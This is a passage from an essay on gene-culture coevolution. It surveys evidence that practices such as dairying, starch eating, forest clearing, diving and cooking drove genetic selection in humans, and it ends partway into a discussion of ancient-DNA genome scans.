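Institutions can take much longer to develop than songs. Wand and Hoyer (2022), in *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, combined records of government, writing, money and other features from 23 regions that developed complex societies. The main period of growth typically lasted about 2,500 years, or 4,000 on a looser definition. In 2,500 years, an allele with a 4% advantage would rise from a frequency of 1% to about 26%, while one with a 1% advantage would reach 2.4%.

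### Which practices last long enough

If *s* varies over time, how far the allele spreads depends on the sum of *s* over all the generations. For example, if a food is popular half the time, an allele that gives a 2% advantage when it's popular and a 1% disadvantage when it isn't spreads about as fast as one with a steady advantage of 0.5%. If the advantage and disadvantage are equal, selection causes no net spread. Genes can therefore adapt to practices that persist, or to the long-run average of practices that come and go.

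Genes can also adapt to what a series of short-lived practices has in common. Recipes may change every century, but if people keep cooking, selection for digesting cooked food continues. Language may be a similar case, since its words change quickly but some of its general features may not.

*Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (2018) stresses how long a norm must last to change genes through selection. Ten generations take two days in an experiment on bacteria, but about 300 years in humans. Bentley and O'Brien emphasise that people can pass on a practice so reliably that selection stays strong and consistent. Both points are right, but they apply to different practices. The table shows the advantage per copy that an allele would need to rise from 1% to 50% frequency in the time each practice or process lasted.

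| Practice or process | Duration in years | Generations | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheulean hand axes | 1,500,000 | 54,000 | 0.009% |
| Farming, since its beginnings | 13,000 | 460 | 1% |
| Small stone blades in northern Asia | at least 3,000 | 107 | 4.4% |
| Main growth of complex societies | 2,500 | 89 | 5.3% |
| Japanese sword-making by the same steps | 700 | 25 | 20% |
| Industrial machinery | 250 | 9 | 67% |

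Early humans made Acheulean hand axes, large stone tools flaked on both faces, for so long that even an allele with an advantage of 0.1% would have had ample time to become common. An advantage of 0.009% might not have been enough, because drift would have overwhelmed it in a small population. Farming has lasted long enough for strongly favoured alleles to become common, but industrial machinery hasn't. The internet has existed for little more than one generation. Traits influenced by many genes could have begun to respond to any of these practices, though they would not have changed much in the nine generations since industrial machinery appeared.

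### Adaptive lag and its limits

When surroundings change faster than genes can, people keep bodies and minds suited to an earlier way of life. Researchers call the delay "adaptive lag" and the resulting poor fit "mismatch". For instance, a strong taste for sugar and fat probably helped people who were often short of food, but it now encourages overeating.

The lag depends on how fast the optimum moves. Suppose again that a trait's average closes 2% of the gap each generation. If the optimum moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation, the average ends up trailing it by half a standard deviation. If the optimum moves ten times faster, the average ends up five standard deviations behind.

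Evolutionary psychologists associated with the University of California at Santa Barbara made adaptive lag central to their account of the mind. Their slogan, quoted by Bolhuis and colleagues, is "Our modern skulls house a Stone Age mind". On this view, the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers, and the genes behind these mechanisms work together so closely that they can't change quickly.

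Bolhuis and colleagues object that selection can act much faster than this school assumes, and that the Stone Age was not one stable environment to which a mind could have adapted. They also point to niche construction, in which people change their own surroundings by building houses, growing crops and creating social institutions. This should limit the lag, because people generally make changes that suit them, such as making warm clothes. By Bentley and O'Brien's figures, the human population has also grown more than a thousandfold since farming began, which suggests that the mismatch can't have harmed reproduction too severely.

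But a growing population may still be unhealthy, and people build what they want, which isn't always good for them. Confectioners make sweets to suit the human taste for sugar, and the sweets rot people's teeth. The lag is probably smallest for problems people notice and can fix quickly, such as cold, and larger where the harm takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its cause.

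## Milk drinking and lactase persistence

The ability of some adults to digest milk is the best-documented case of a genetic response to culture. Milk contains the sugar lactose, which the body can absorb only after the enzyme lactase splits it into two simpler sugars in the small intestine. Mammals make plenty of lactase when young but much less after weaning. In humans, the decline can begin by age three. Undigested lactose passes into the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing wind, cramps and diarrhoea. According to *Hunting for the LCT-13910\*T Allele*, about 35% of the world's adults can still digest lactose, a trait called lactase persistence.

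### One switch, several mutations

People who stop making lactase still have a working gene for it, *LCT*. They differ from people who keep making it in a stretch of DNA that acts as a switch for *LCT*, about 14,000 letters away inside a neighbouring gene called *MCM6*. A single changed letter there can keep *LCT* switched on for life, and one copy of the changed version is enough.

*World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles* reports good laboratory evidence for at least five such mutations, each with its own origin. *Neanderthal adaptive introgression shaped LCT enhancer region diversity* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists where they occur. The Eurasian allele, a T in place of a C, is found in Europe, Central Asia and South Asia. A second mutation, five DNA letters away, is the main one in Arabia and also occurs in Africa. Three more occur in eastern and southern Africa. All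 five lie within about 100 letters of one another.

Drift, migration or selection on a neighbouring allele can make a single allele common, but these processes are much less likely to spread several different mutations with the same effect among herding peoples on different continents. Lactase persistence is also almost absent where people traditionally had no animals to milk, as in Oceania and most of the Americas.

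### Which came first

This pattern alone can't rule out the older idea that persistence spread before dairying did. In 1997, the anthropologists Clare Holden and Ruth Mace tested which came first by comparing living populations. Danes and Swedes, for example, share ancestors who may have passed on both the cows and the allele, so they don't count as two independent cases. Holden and Mace therefore placed populations on a family tree and estimated where on the tree each trait arose. Their results favoured the view that dairying came first.

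Archaeologists have since found more direct evidence in broken pots. Fat soaks into unglazed clay during cooking and can survive for thousands of years, and its carbon isotopes show whether it came from the milk or the flesh of cattle, sheep and goats. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) compiled 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. Milk fat was widespread in Europe from the beginning of farming. Greece was the main exception, with almost no sign of milk in more than 190 residues, though people there may have kept milk in other containers.

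Almost all of those early dairy farmers lacked the Eurasian allele. In *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*, Segurel, Guarino-Vignon and colleagues (2020) looked for it in the DNA of 1,434 ancient Eurasians, sampling one copy per person.

| Period | Region | Copies with the allele | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000–4,000 years ago | Europe | 3 of 259 | 1.2% |
| 5,000–4,000 years ago | Central Asia | 0 of 64 | 0% |
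| 4,000–3,000 years ago | Both | 13 of 280 | 4.6% |
| Last 3,000 years | Europe | 61 of 198 | 30.8% |
| Last 3,000 years | Central Asia | 4 of 72 | 5.6% |

The allele therefore became common in Europe only in the late Bronze Age and the Iron Age, thousands of years after dairying began. Its origin is less certain. The earliest carrier reported by Segurel and colleagues lived in Ukraine about 6,000 years ago, but Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026), in *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, could not confirm this case. They found only one DNA fragment with the allele, and DNA decay can cause the same change from C to T. They also warn that researchers often infer a missing letter from the surrounding DNA, which can misidentify people as carriers because some had the same surrounding DNA without the mutation.

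The long delay is compatible with early selection. By the formula for steady selection, an allele takes as long to rise from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. A few hundred skeletons from the first period would probably show no trace of the allele. Evershed and colleagues find that the allele's rise is consistent with selection since the early Neolithic, when farming began.

Estimates of the strength of that selection have fallen. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps* reports that an early analysis of living people's DNA put the advantage at 9–19%, and gives its own estimate of 2.5%, with a range from 0.3% to 19%. Using ancient DNA, Evershed and colleagues estimate an advantage of 1.1–1.7% per generation across Europe and western and central Asia. That is still strong compared with the median advantage of 0.43% per copy in the ancient-DNA scan by Akbari and colleagues. Regional estimates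 are much less precise. The estimate for the British Isles ranges from 1% to 6.3% because the ancient sample there contains only nine copies of the allele.

### Milk, famine and disease in Europe

If people who could digest milk did better because they got more food from it, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk. Evershed and colleagues tested this with a model in which the strength of selection in each place and period depended on the share of fat residues that came from milk. They compared how probable the observed ancient alleles were under this model and under one in which selection was the same everywhere. They repeated the test with other possible causes of selection.

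| What the strength of selection depended on | How much more probable the ancient alleles were than under constant selection |
|---|---|
| Milk fat in pottery | No more probable |
| Share of wild animals among animal bones | 34 times |
| Density of settlement | 284 times |
| Rises and falls in population | 689 times |

Simulations showed that the method could have detected an effect of milk use even if the pottery data were moderately noisy.

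The team also compared milk use among people with and without the allele in UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. Those without the allele were almost as likely to use mainly dairy milk (91.9%) as those with it (93.3%). These percentages don't measure how much milk people drank, but people with the allele also reported drinking only slightly more milk on the previous day. The allele made no meaningful difference to death rates, bone density or number of children.

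Evershed and colleagues therefore suggest that early farmers drank milk whether or not they could digest it, and that this was usually harmless but became dangerous when they were starving or ill. After a failed harvest, people might have finished their cheese and turned to fresh milk, which contains more lactose, and diarrhoea can kill someone who is badly malnourished. Infections that cause diarrhoea could have had a similar effect, and would have spread more easily as settlements became denser and people lived close to animals. The model uses population fluctuations as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease.

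This explains why a trait with so little effect in modern Britain could once have mattered a great deal, but the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Any factor that was high where and when the allele spread would do well in such a test, even if it wasn't the cause. The pottery measure also has a weakness. Cheese and butter leave milk fat in a pot but contain much less lactose than fresh milk, so a region could have had many pots with traces of milk fat but little fresh milk. The results therefore count against total dairying as the explanation, but not against the amount of fresh milk people drank.

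Sunlight also predicted the allele's rise better than constant selection did. This fits the calcium assimilation hypothesis, an older idea discussed in *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* (Gerbault, Moret and colleagues, 2009). People in the far north get too little sun to make enough vitamin D, which the body needs to absorb calcium, so milk might have helped them. But sunlight varies with latitude, as do many other things, including the routes by which people and alleles moved across Europe. The hypothesis also can't explain strong selection in sunny Africa and Arabia, where milk may have been more valuable as a clean source of water.

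### Herders who ferment their milk

In Central Asia, dairying led to very little genetic change. Mongols get about 35% of their energy from dairy products in summer, and people in northern Kazakhstan were drinking mare's milk 5,500 years ago. Yet Segurel and colleagues tested 963 people from 30 Central Asian populations and found that only 12.2% of herders had the lactase persistence allele, compared with 17.5% of farmers, who depend less on animals.

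The allele has stayed at about 5% in the region since the Iron Age, although it had plenty of time to spread. If lactase persistence had given a 4% advantage for the past 3,000 years, the allele would now be at about 51%, and three-quarters of people would be able to digest lactose.

Segurel and colleagues think that fermentation made lactase persistence largely unnecessary. Central Asian herders traditionally don't drink raw milk. They add small amounts of heated milk to tea, or make yoghurt, curds, butter and a mildly alcoholic drink of fermented mare's milk, which Mongols call *airag*. Fresh mare's milk has about 6.6 grams of lactose per 100 grams, more than cow's milk, but the fermented drink has between 0.2 and 4. Its bacteria also survive in the gut and keep breaking down lactose there. In people who can't digest lactose, yoghurt and kefir cause 60–80% fewer symptoms than unfermented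 milk. Bacteria already living in the colon may also adapt, though Segurel and colleagues have no direct evidence of this in Central Asia.

People without lactase can still get fat, protein and calcium from fermented milk, but not glucose from the remaining lactose. In the threshold model, fermentation therefore reduces *b*, the benefit to carriers who follow the practice. If everyone drinks milk and the allele gives a 5% advantage, its frequency would rise from 1% to 50% in about 2,600 years. If fermentation removed four-fifths of that advantage, the same rise would take about 13,000 years.

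Migration may have kept the allele's frequency down on the steppe, where East Asian hunter-gatherers who had taken up herding spread west and partly replaced earlier peoples. These migrants probably lacked the allele. But migration can't easily explain the allele's low frequency in Armenia, where the population has changed relatively little in 6,000 years. Antonosyan and colleagues looked for milk proteins in hardened dental plaque from 77 ancient Armenians. Mouth proteins had survived well in 60 of them, and 16 of these had traces of milk, the earliest from the Middle Bronze Age, which began there around 2500 BC. Yet the Eurasian allele has a frequency of only about 6–8% in modern Armenians, and the Arabian and African ones are absent. Antonosyan and colleagues suggest that *matsun*, the local yoghurt, made persistence less useful.

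But Europeans were also making cheese by about 7,000 years ago, so ignorance of milk processing can't explain why selection for lactase persistence was stronger there. Segurel and colleagues point out that northern Europeans and the African peoples with high persistence traditionally keep cattle, which may give more milk than sheep or goats. They also doubt that worse famines explain the difference, because hungry animals stop giving milk. This objection counts against Evershed and colleagues' famine hypothesis but may not refute it, because a crop disease could ruin a harvest without harming the pasture.

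### Two herding peoples in South Asia

South Asia produces more dairy than any other region, but dairying doesn't seem to have favoured the allele in most people there. Kerdoncuff and colleagues studied about 8,000 genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The allele arrived with herders from the Eurasian steppe, who began mixing with local people around 3,500 years ago. In most groups, it is about as common as expected from their share of steppe ancestry, so selection isn't needed to explain its frequency.

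The exceptions are the only two herding peoples in the sample, the Gujjar of Pakistan and the Toda, who keep buffalo in the hills of southern India. The Toda get only about 8% of their ancestry from the steppe, but 61% of their copies are the steppe version, and 89% of them can digest lactose. Kerdoncuff and colleagues simulated populations that shrank to various sizes, some as small as ten people, and found drift very unlikely to produce such high frequencies. They estimate that persistence gave an advantage of about 3.5% among the Toda and 3.1% among the Gujjar, although a severe population bottleneck makes the Toda figure less certain.

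The Toda and Gujjar herders probably suffered much the same famines and diseases as their neighbours, but only the herders show strong selection for lactase persistence. This is some of the best evidence that milk itself mattered. Hunger and infection can't have been enough to drive this selection without heavy use of milk, and possibly of fresh milk in particular. The Toda drink fresh milk and also make yoghurt, butter and cheese, but nobody has compared how much raw and fermented milk the different groups consume.

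### Was the allele selected for milk at all?

Selection also acted on this part of the genome before anyone kept dairy animals. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* finds that selection near *LCT* began thousands of years before the persistence allele appeared. Ma and colleagues found something similar in East Asia. Among northern Han Chinese, about a quarter of the copies of this region are a version inherited from Neanderthals, which selection began to favour roughly 25,000 years ago. This version contains none of the five known persistence mutations and is linked to white blood cell counts and to the activity of nearby genes in immune cells.

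Ma and colleagues conclude that either selection favoured this region for different reasons in different populations, or milk drinking did not drive it even in Europe and Africa. The European version of the region is linked to similar changes in the activity of the same neighbouring genes, so an immune benefit might have helped it spread.

The first possibility seems much more likely. The East Asian version is a different piece of DNA, so its history doesn't show why the Eurasian allele spread. An explanation based only on immunity would also have to account for separate mutations in the lactase switch among herders in Africa and Arabia, and for strong selection in two herding peoples of South Asia but not in their neighbours. Immunity could still have contributed in Europe, in which case estimates of milk's advantage there are too high.

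Culture did change human genes in this case, but the change took thousands of years and affected when the body makes one enzyme, lactase. It did not require a new organ or ability, since babies can already digest milk. Elsewhere, people got most of the same benefit by fermenting milk with bacteria, a method that a neighbour could copy within days.

### From genes back to dairying

It is much less clear whether persistence changed dairying in turn. In the usual account, people who could digest milk came to rely more heavily on their herds, which strengthened selection for the allele. Kasser and colleagues say only that persistence may have affected dairying.

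The evidence from Europe doesn't fit the usual account well. Milk use was already widespread when almost nobody had the allele. In the British Isles, the proportion of residues from milk gradually declined over the following millennia, while the allele rose from near absence to about 75% today. People also don't need the allele to start consuming milk on a large scale. China's milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades, although few Chinese adults are lactase persistent.

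Persistence might still have affected which dairy foods people ate, for example by encouraging them to drink more milk fresh and make less of it into cheese. Finding that populations with high persistence drink more fresh milk today wouldn't show this, because the drinking could have come first and favoured the allele. Researchers would need evidence that fresh milk became more popular after persistence was already common. Fat in pots can't provide this, but proteins in dental plaque might help, since much of the whey protein drains away when people make cheese. Yoghurt keeps whey protein, however, so they would not always distinguish fresh milk from fermented.

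## Other bodily changes linked to food, farming and diving

Most other proposed genetic responses to culture lack a comparison as clean as the one between South Asia's herders and their neighbours. An allele may have spread while people were taking up farming, but they were also migrating, crowding into villages and catching new diseases, and any of these changes could have favoured it. To show that a practice caused the selection, researchers need to know what the allele does and have evidence that selection was stronger where people followed the practice than where they didn't. The table ranks seven cases from best to least supported.

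| Practice | Gene or trait | Did selection act? | Does the change suit the practice? | Evidence that the practice caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating starchy crops | *AMY1* | Probably, in at least two regions | Yes | Fairly good |
| Clearing forest for yams | Sickle-cell allele | Certainly | Yes, through malaria | Moderate |
| Diving for food | *PDE10A* | Probably | Yes | Moderate, but from one people |
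| Changing sources of fat | *FADS* genes | Yes | Yes | Mixed, because the dates fit badly |
| Brewing from rice | *ADH1B* | Yes | Possibly | Weak |
| Growing maize | *ABCA1* | Probably | Possibly | Weak |
| Cooking | Teeth, jaws and guts | Probably | Yes | Weak, because nobody knows when cooking began |

### Starch

Farmers get much of their energy from starchy foods such as bread, rice and potatoes. The enzyme amylase breaks starch down into sugars. People make it in their saliva, using the gene *AMY1*, and in the pancreas, using two related genes. People have two copies of most genes, but *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues, 2024) reported between 2 and 20 copies of *AMY1* per person. *Diet and the evolution of human amylase gene copy number variation* (Perry and colleagues, 2007) had shown that people with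 more copies have more amylase in their saliva, and that populations with starchy diets have more copies on average.

Bolognini and colleagues repeated the comparison with 382 people from 33 populations, and again found more copies among farmers than among hunters, fishers and herders. But neighbouring farming peoples often share ancestors as well as diets, so this difference alone doesn't show selection. For years, geneticists looked for recent selection near the gene without finding it. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals* describes only a much older sweep, in which several copies replaced a single one early in human history.

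The searches may have failed because *AMY1* changes quickly. Bolognini and colleagues estimate that people gain or lose copies about 10,000 times as often as a single DNA letter mutates. The same number of copies therefore turns up beside many different stretches of DNA, and methods that look for one stretch spreading through a population will miss a rise in the number of copies. Bolognini and colleagues counted the copies directly in 533 ancient genomes from Europe and western Asia. The average number of *AMY1* copies per person rose by about 2.9 over 12,000 years, and the share of versions of the region with extra amylase genes rose from about 12% to 86%.

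Three methods gave an average selection coefficient of about 1.8% to 2.7%, similar to many estimates for lactase persistence. One allowed for migration and population growth, and none of its simulations without selection produced as large a rise. By the simple formula for steady selection, the rise requires an advantage of about 0.9% per copy of the favoured version, roughly twice the median in the ancient-DNA scan by Akbari and colleagues.

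The timing is less clear. Bolognini and colleagues find that selection was strongest between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and has since weakened almost to nothing. But most of the ancient genomes come from Europe, which farming reached only about 8,500 years ago. Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*, place the increase among European farmers mainly in the last 4,000 years. They found no significant difference between farmers and foragers from 9,000 to 4,000 years ago, when the two groups lived side by side in Europe. But they had only 68 ancient genomes, far fewer than Bolognini and colleagues, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. They also warn that Anatolian farmers may have brought extra copies as they replaced European foragers.

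The extra copies existed long before farming. Bolognini and colleagues date the first duplication to more than 279,000 years ago, and Yilmaz and colleagues think it could be 800,000 years old. A man who lived in Siberia 45,000 years ago had six copies, and European foragers already had between four and eight. Selection after farming began therefore acted on existing variation.

Evidence from the Andes makes it more likely that starch was the cause. In *Rapid adaptive increase of amylase gene copy number in Indigenous Andeans*, Scheer, Landau and colleagues (2026) compared 3,723 people from 85 populations and found the most copies of the amylase gene among Indigenous Andeans in Peru. About 60% of them have ten or more, according to Nature Asia. Scheer and colleagues estimate that a version with at least five copies had a 1.24% advantage and began to spread about 10,000 years ago, around when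 people in the region domesticated the potato. The ancestors of these Andeans probably had both high and low copy numbers before they grew potatoes, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). The Akimel O'odham of Arizona and northern Mexico also have very high numbers, but the sample included too few of them to test for selection (Archaeology Magazine, *Genetic Study Offers Clues to Survival in the Peruvian Andes*, 2026).

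Mice, rats, pigs and dogs have also gained extra amylase genes, each independently. *Independent amylase gene copy number bursts correlate with dietary preferences in mammals* (Pajic, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2019) connects such gains with diet. Dogs and pigs didn't share the migrations or diseases of Andean farmers, but many of them ate human leftovers.

A starchy diet can also come from foraging. In *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation*, Ishiya, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) sequenced the genome of a woman who lived about 8,250 years ago among the Jomon, a foraging people of Japan. She had about nine copies, thousands of years before rice farming reached Japan. Her rock shelter contained the remains of walnuts, chestnuts and acorns or other parts of oaks. One woman can't establish an average for the Jomon, but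 her genome is a reason to treat starch, rather than farming itself, as the likely source of selection.

Researchers still don't know how extra copies helped people survive or have children. Studies conflict on whether the copies affect body weight or diabetes. *Human and bacterial genetic variation shape oral microbiomes and health*, which uses data from 490,415 people in UK Biobank, finds effects on mouth bacteria and oral health. Extra copies may do some harm, since Bolognini and colleagues cite a link with tooth decay.

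### Malaria and cleared forest

Natural selection has undoubtedly acted on the sickle-cell allele. A child with one copy is about 90% less likely to develop severe malaria, while a child with two copies has sickle-cell disease, which was usually fatal before modern medicine. How much farming contributed to this selection is uncertain. The anthropologist Frank Livingstone proposed in 1958 that West African farmers spread malaria-carrying mosquitoes by cutting down forest.

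The allele's frequency should settle where its benefit and harm balance. Suppose malaria kills a fraction *m* of people without the allele, everyone with one copy survives, and everyone with two copies dies young. The frequency then settles at:

p = m / (m + 1)

If malaria kills 10% of people without the allele, *p* is about 9%. If clearing the forest raises deaths to 20%, *p* rises to about 17%. The allele should therefore be more common among peoples who clear more forest, if their surroundings are otherwise similar.

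Hünemeier, Amorim and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Responses to a Constructed Niche*, identify the yam farmers in the standard example as speakers of Kwa languages. The anthropologist William Durham found that the allele was less common among other Kwa speakers, who farmed differently. This is a good comparison because the groups are related, though they may also differ in rainfall and other conditions that affect mosquitoes.

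The allele may be older than farming. Guillaume Laval and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it arose at least 22,000 years ago among the ancestors of today's African farmers, and that rainforest hunter-gatherers acquired it from them within about the last 6,000 years. If so, malaria was already a danger somewhere in Africa before yam farming began. Clearing the forest could still have made the allele more useful locally, which is the claim Durham's comparison supports.

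### Diving

The Bajau of Southeast Asia have lived off the sea for more than 1,000 years. According to *Protective alleles and precision healthcare in crewed spaceflight*, they dive as deep as 73 metres with only wooden goggles, and some dive for five hours a day. The spleen stores red blood cells and squeezes them into the bloodstream during a dive, so a larger spleen can supply more oxygen. In 2018, Melissa Ilardo and colleagues reported that Bajau spleens were about 50% larger than those of the Saluan, a neighbouring people who live mainly on land. The team also found signs of selection on variants of the gene *PDE10A* that are associated with larger spleens.

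Bajau who didn't dive had spleens as large as those of Bajau who did, so Ilardo and colleagues concluded that their large spleens were genetic rather than an effect of diving during a person's life. Later research makes that conclusion less secure. *Apnoea as a novel method to improve exercise performance* describes studies in which eight weeks of breath-hold training enlarged the spleen, although a six-week study found no such effect. *Spleen Size and Function in Sherpa Living High, Sherpa Living Low* reports that spleens were largest in Sherpa at high altitude, smaller in Sherpa who lived lower down, and smallest in Nepalese lowlanders, which suggests that both ancestry and surroundings affect spleen size.

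*PDE10A* probably acts through thyroid hormone. The favoured variants reduce the gene's activity, which appears to raise levels of the hormone, and *An Erythropoietin-Independent Mechanism of Erythrocytic Precursor Proliferation Underlies Hypoxia Tolerance* links this to the production of red blood cells. Mice given a drug that blocks the gene's enzyme had more red cells. But *Differential splenic responses to hyperoxic breathing at high altitude* points out that the enzyme may also affect the muscle that makes the spleen contract, so the variants might help divers in more than one way.

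A thousand years is also a very short time for selection. An allele that began at 10% would need an advantage of about 6% per copy to reach 50% in 36 generations. Selection that strong is possible in a dangerous occupation, but the Bajau or their ancestors may have been diving for much longer than the historical record shows.

Studies of other diving peoples could show whether diving was the cause, but so far they haven't repeated the Bajau result. Japan's Ama divers did not have larger spleens than a comparison group, though that group was taller and heavier. *Genetic and training adaptations in the Haenyeo divers of Jeju, Korea* compared the women who dive off the island of Jeju with other women and found no difference in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Selection need not have changed the same organ in every diving people, so these results don't refute the Bajau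 case, though it remains evidence from only one people.

### Fish, meat and plant oils

The body needs certain long polyunsaturated fats, especially in the brain. People can get these fats from fish and meat, or make them from shorter plant fats, using enzymes encoded by the genes *FADS1* and *FADS2*. Faster enzymes should therefore benefit a population that switches from meat to grain, and be less useful to one that lives on fish and seals.

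Selection seems to have acted in opposite directions in different populations. An allele that speeds up the conversion became common in Europe after farming arrived, while selection among the Inuit of Greenland favoured alleles that slow it down. Kasser and colleagues mention the Inuit case as a possible genetic response to a diet of marine animals. It is hard to explain opposite changes under opposite diets unless dietary fat played a part.

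The dates fit specific practices less well. Sara and Iain Mathieson showed in 2018 that early farmers brought the fast allele into Europe about 8,500 years ago, but found no strong selection on it until much later, perhaps the Bronze Age. The first increase came from migration, and the later one may reflect a further change in diet. The slow alleles are also common among Indigenous peoples far south of the Inuit. Selection on them probably began in a shared ancestral population, long before the Inuit settled Greenland, so the present Inuit way of life can't be the original cause.

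### Rice, alcohol and maize

An allele of *ADH1B* makes the body convert alcohol more quickly into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that can cause flushing and nausea. Carriers are less likely to become alcoholics. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps* found the allele at a frequency of 71% in a Chinese sample and clearly rejected the possibility that it had spread by chance. The allele's spread more likely began with a new mutation (78% probability) than with existing variation (22%).

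Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, tested 2,275 people from 38 populations across China. The allele's frequency changes steadily from east to west, and they connect this pattern with the spread of rice farming. People can ferment rice into alcohol, so an allele that discouraged heavy drinking might have been useful. But rice farmers also migrated, and migration would also produce a gradual change in frequency.

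The evidence for selection on *ADH1B* is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* finds that selection also favoured the allele independently in Southwest Asia, where the first farmers grew wheat and barley, so rice can't explain it there. Alcohol in general might, although according to the paper protection from alcoholism is unlikely to have been the advantage. Europeans have also been drinking for thousands of years, yet the allele is rare among them. *Ethnic Related Selection for an ADH Class I Variant within East Asia* notes that enzymes of this family take part in many other processes in the body, so the benefit may have been unrelated to alcohol.

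The case for maize is similar. An allele of *ABCA1* found only in people with Native American ancestry reduces how much cholesterol cells export by 27%. Hünemeier and colleagues suggest that it helped people store energy and survive when harvests failed. Its frequency averages about 15% in Mexico and Central America, where it correlates with the amount of ancient maize pollen. But they also report a frequency of 31% among the Xavante, whom they class as Brazilian foragers, which is higher than in any Mesoamerican farming people they list. Many of the samples are small, and chance could have changed the frequencies greatly in small populations.

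### Cooking

Cooking softens food and makes it easier to digest. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that people have adapted to it so thoroughly that they can no longer do well without it. Our teeth and jaws are small, and our guts are only about 60% of the size expected for a primate of our weight. In a German survey of people who ate mostly raw food, about 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. Wrangham attributes the first cooking to *Homo erectus*, nearly two million years ago, because its teeth were smaller than those of earlier species and its skeleton suggests a smaller gut. The energy saved could have gone to a larger brain.

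No widely accepted traces of controlled fire are that old. Burnt bone and plant ash from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa date from about one million years ago, and heated fish teeth from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel from about 780,000 years ago. Signs of regular fire use become common only after about 400,000 years ago. In 2025, archaeologists reported evidence that people were making fire around that time at Barnham in eastern England. They found baked sediment, flint axes cracked by heat and two pieces of iron pyrite, which gives off sparks when struck with flint. The previous oldest evidence of people making fire, rather than collecting it from wildfires, was about 50,000 years old. Wind and water easily destroy the remains of a small fire, so older hearths may have disappeared, but Wrangham's date depends mostly on the anatomy that cooking is supposed to explain.

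Stone tools could have produced some of the same changes. In 2016, Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman measured how hard people had to chew raw meat and roots. They calculated that early humans who got a third of their food from meat, and who sliced the meat and pounded the roots, would have needed 17% fewer chews and 26% less chewing force. Smaller teeth could therefore have evolved before cooking.

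Amylase offers some independent evidence, since the enzyme works much better on cooked starch than on raw. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that cooking might explain the first wave of *AMY1* duplications, several hundred thousand years ago. Yilmaz and colleagues found apparent duplications in some Neanderthals, which would make the duplications older still, but Bolognini and colleagues found none in the three Neanderthals they examined. Even a date of 800,000 years ago would be more than a million years after *Homo erectus* originated. The earliest direct sign of cooked starch that Janiak (2019) mentions in *Of starch and spit* comes from hearths used 120,000 years ago.

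Some of the reduction in jaw size since farming began may not be genetic. Bone grows in response to use, and children who eat soft food put less strain on their jaws. When Lieberman and colleagues raised hyraxes, small plant-eating mammals, on either cooked or raw food, those given cooked food grew smaller lower faces within a single lifetime.

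## What genome scans show about metabolism, immunity and the mind

Researchers studying milk, starch or diving start with a cultural practice and look for a gene that evolved in response. In a genome scan, geneticists instead test millions of positions in the DNA for signs of selection, and only then ask what the selected alleles do. Scans can therefore find genetic responses that nobody thought to look for. They can also test whether selection acted on genes that affect the brain, which matters most for the claim that people built civilisation with unchanged minds.

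### The dispute over acceleration

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), the anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues argued that selection had sped up greatly in the last 40,000 years. When a new allele spreads fast, a long block of surrounding DNA spreads with it. Reshuffling between generations gradually shortens the block, so long blocks that many people share are a sign of recent selection. Hawks and his colleagues found hundreds of these blocks in living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry.

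Hawks and his colleagues then worked out what human DNA would look like if selection had always favoured new alleles at this rate. Many more alleles would have reached 100%, each wiping out much of the variation around it. People would have at most a tenth of the genetic variation they have now, and nearly 100 times as many long blocks would have reached high frequency. The team concluded that the rate must have risen, because new ways of life created new selection and larger populations produced more useful mutations. Mattmiller (2007) reported for the University of Wisconsin that Hawks put the rate over the past 5,000 years at roughly 100 times that of any other period.

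Hernandez, Kelley and colleagues (2011) looked for completed sweeps in 179 genomes and found few, as they reported in *Classic selective sweeps were rare in recent human evolution*. If protein-changing mutations had often swept through the whole population, variation around them should be unusually low. It was no lower than around mutations that leave the protein unchanged, so classic sweeps can't have been the main form of adaptation over the past 250,000 years or so. Hawks replied that signs of recent selection are abundant but nearly all come from incomplete sweeps (quoted in Collins 2012, *Selective sweeps in humans*).

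The two findings are compatible, but the argument for acceleration depends on favoured alleles staying favoured. If selection often changes direction, alleles could have started to spread equally often throughout human history but seldom reached fixation.

Several scans before 2026 made recent selection look rare. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev reviewed them in *Where are the recent selective sweeps?* One scan, of about 3,000 living Britons, found three regions of the genome under strong selection in the past 2,000–3,000 years. Another, of 230 ancient Eurasians, found 12. Gusev thought these 12 were probably outliers, not a sign that many more remained undetected.

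### Separating selection from ancestry

The scan by Akbari and colleagues, published in April 2026, is far larger. It covers 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. The DNA data for 10,016 of the ancient people were new.

Size alone would not have solved the problem of migration, which changes allele frequencies much more than selection does. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether the date when people lived helps to predict their alleles once their ancestry is known. For each of 9.7 million variants, they fitted this equation:

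ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + st + g

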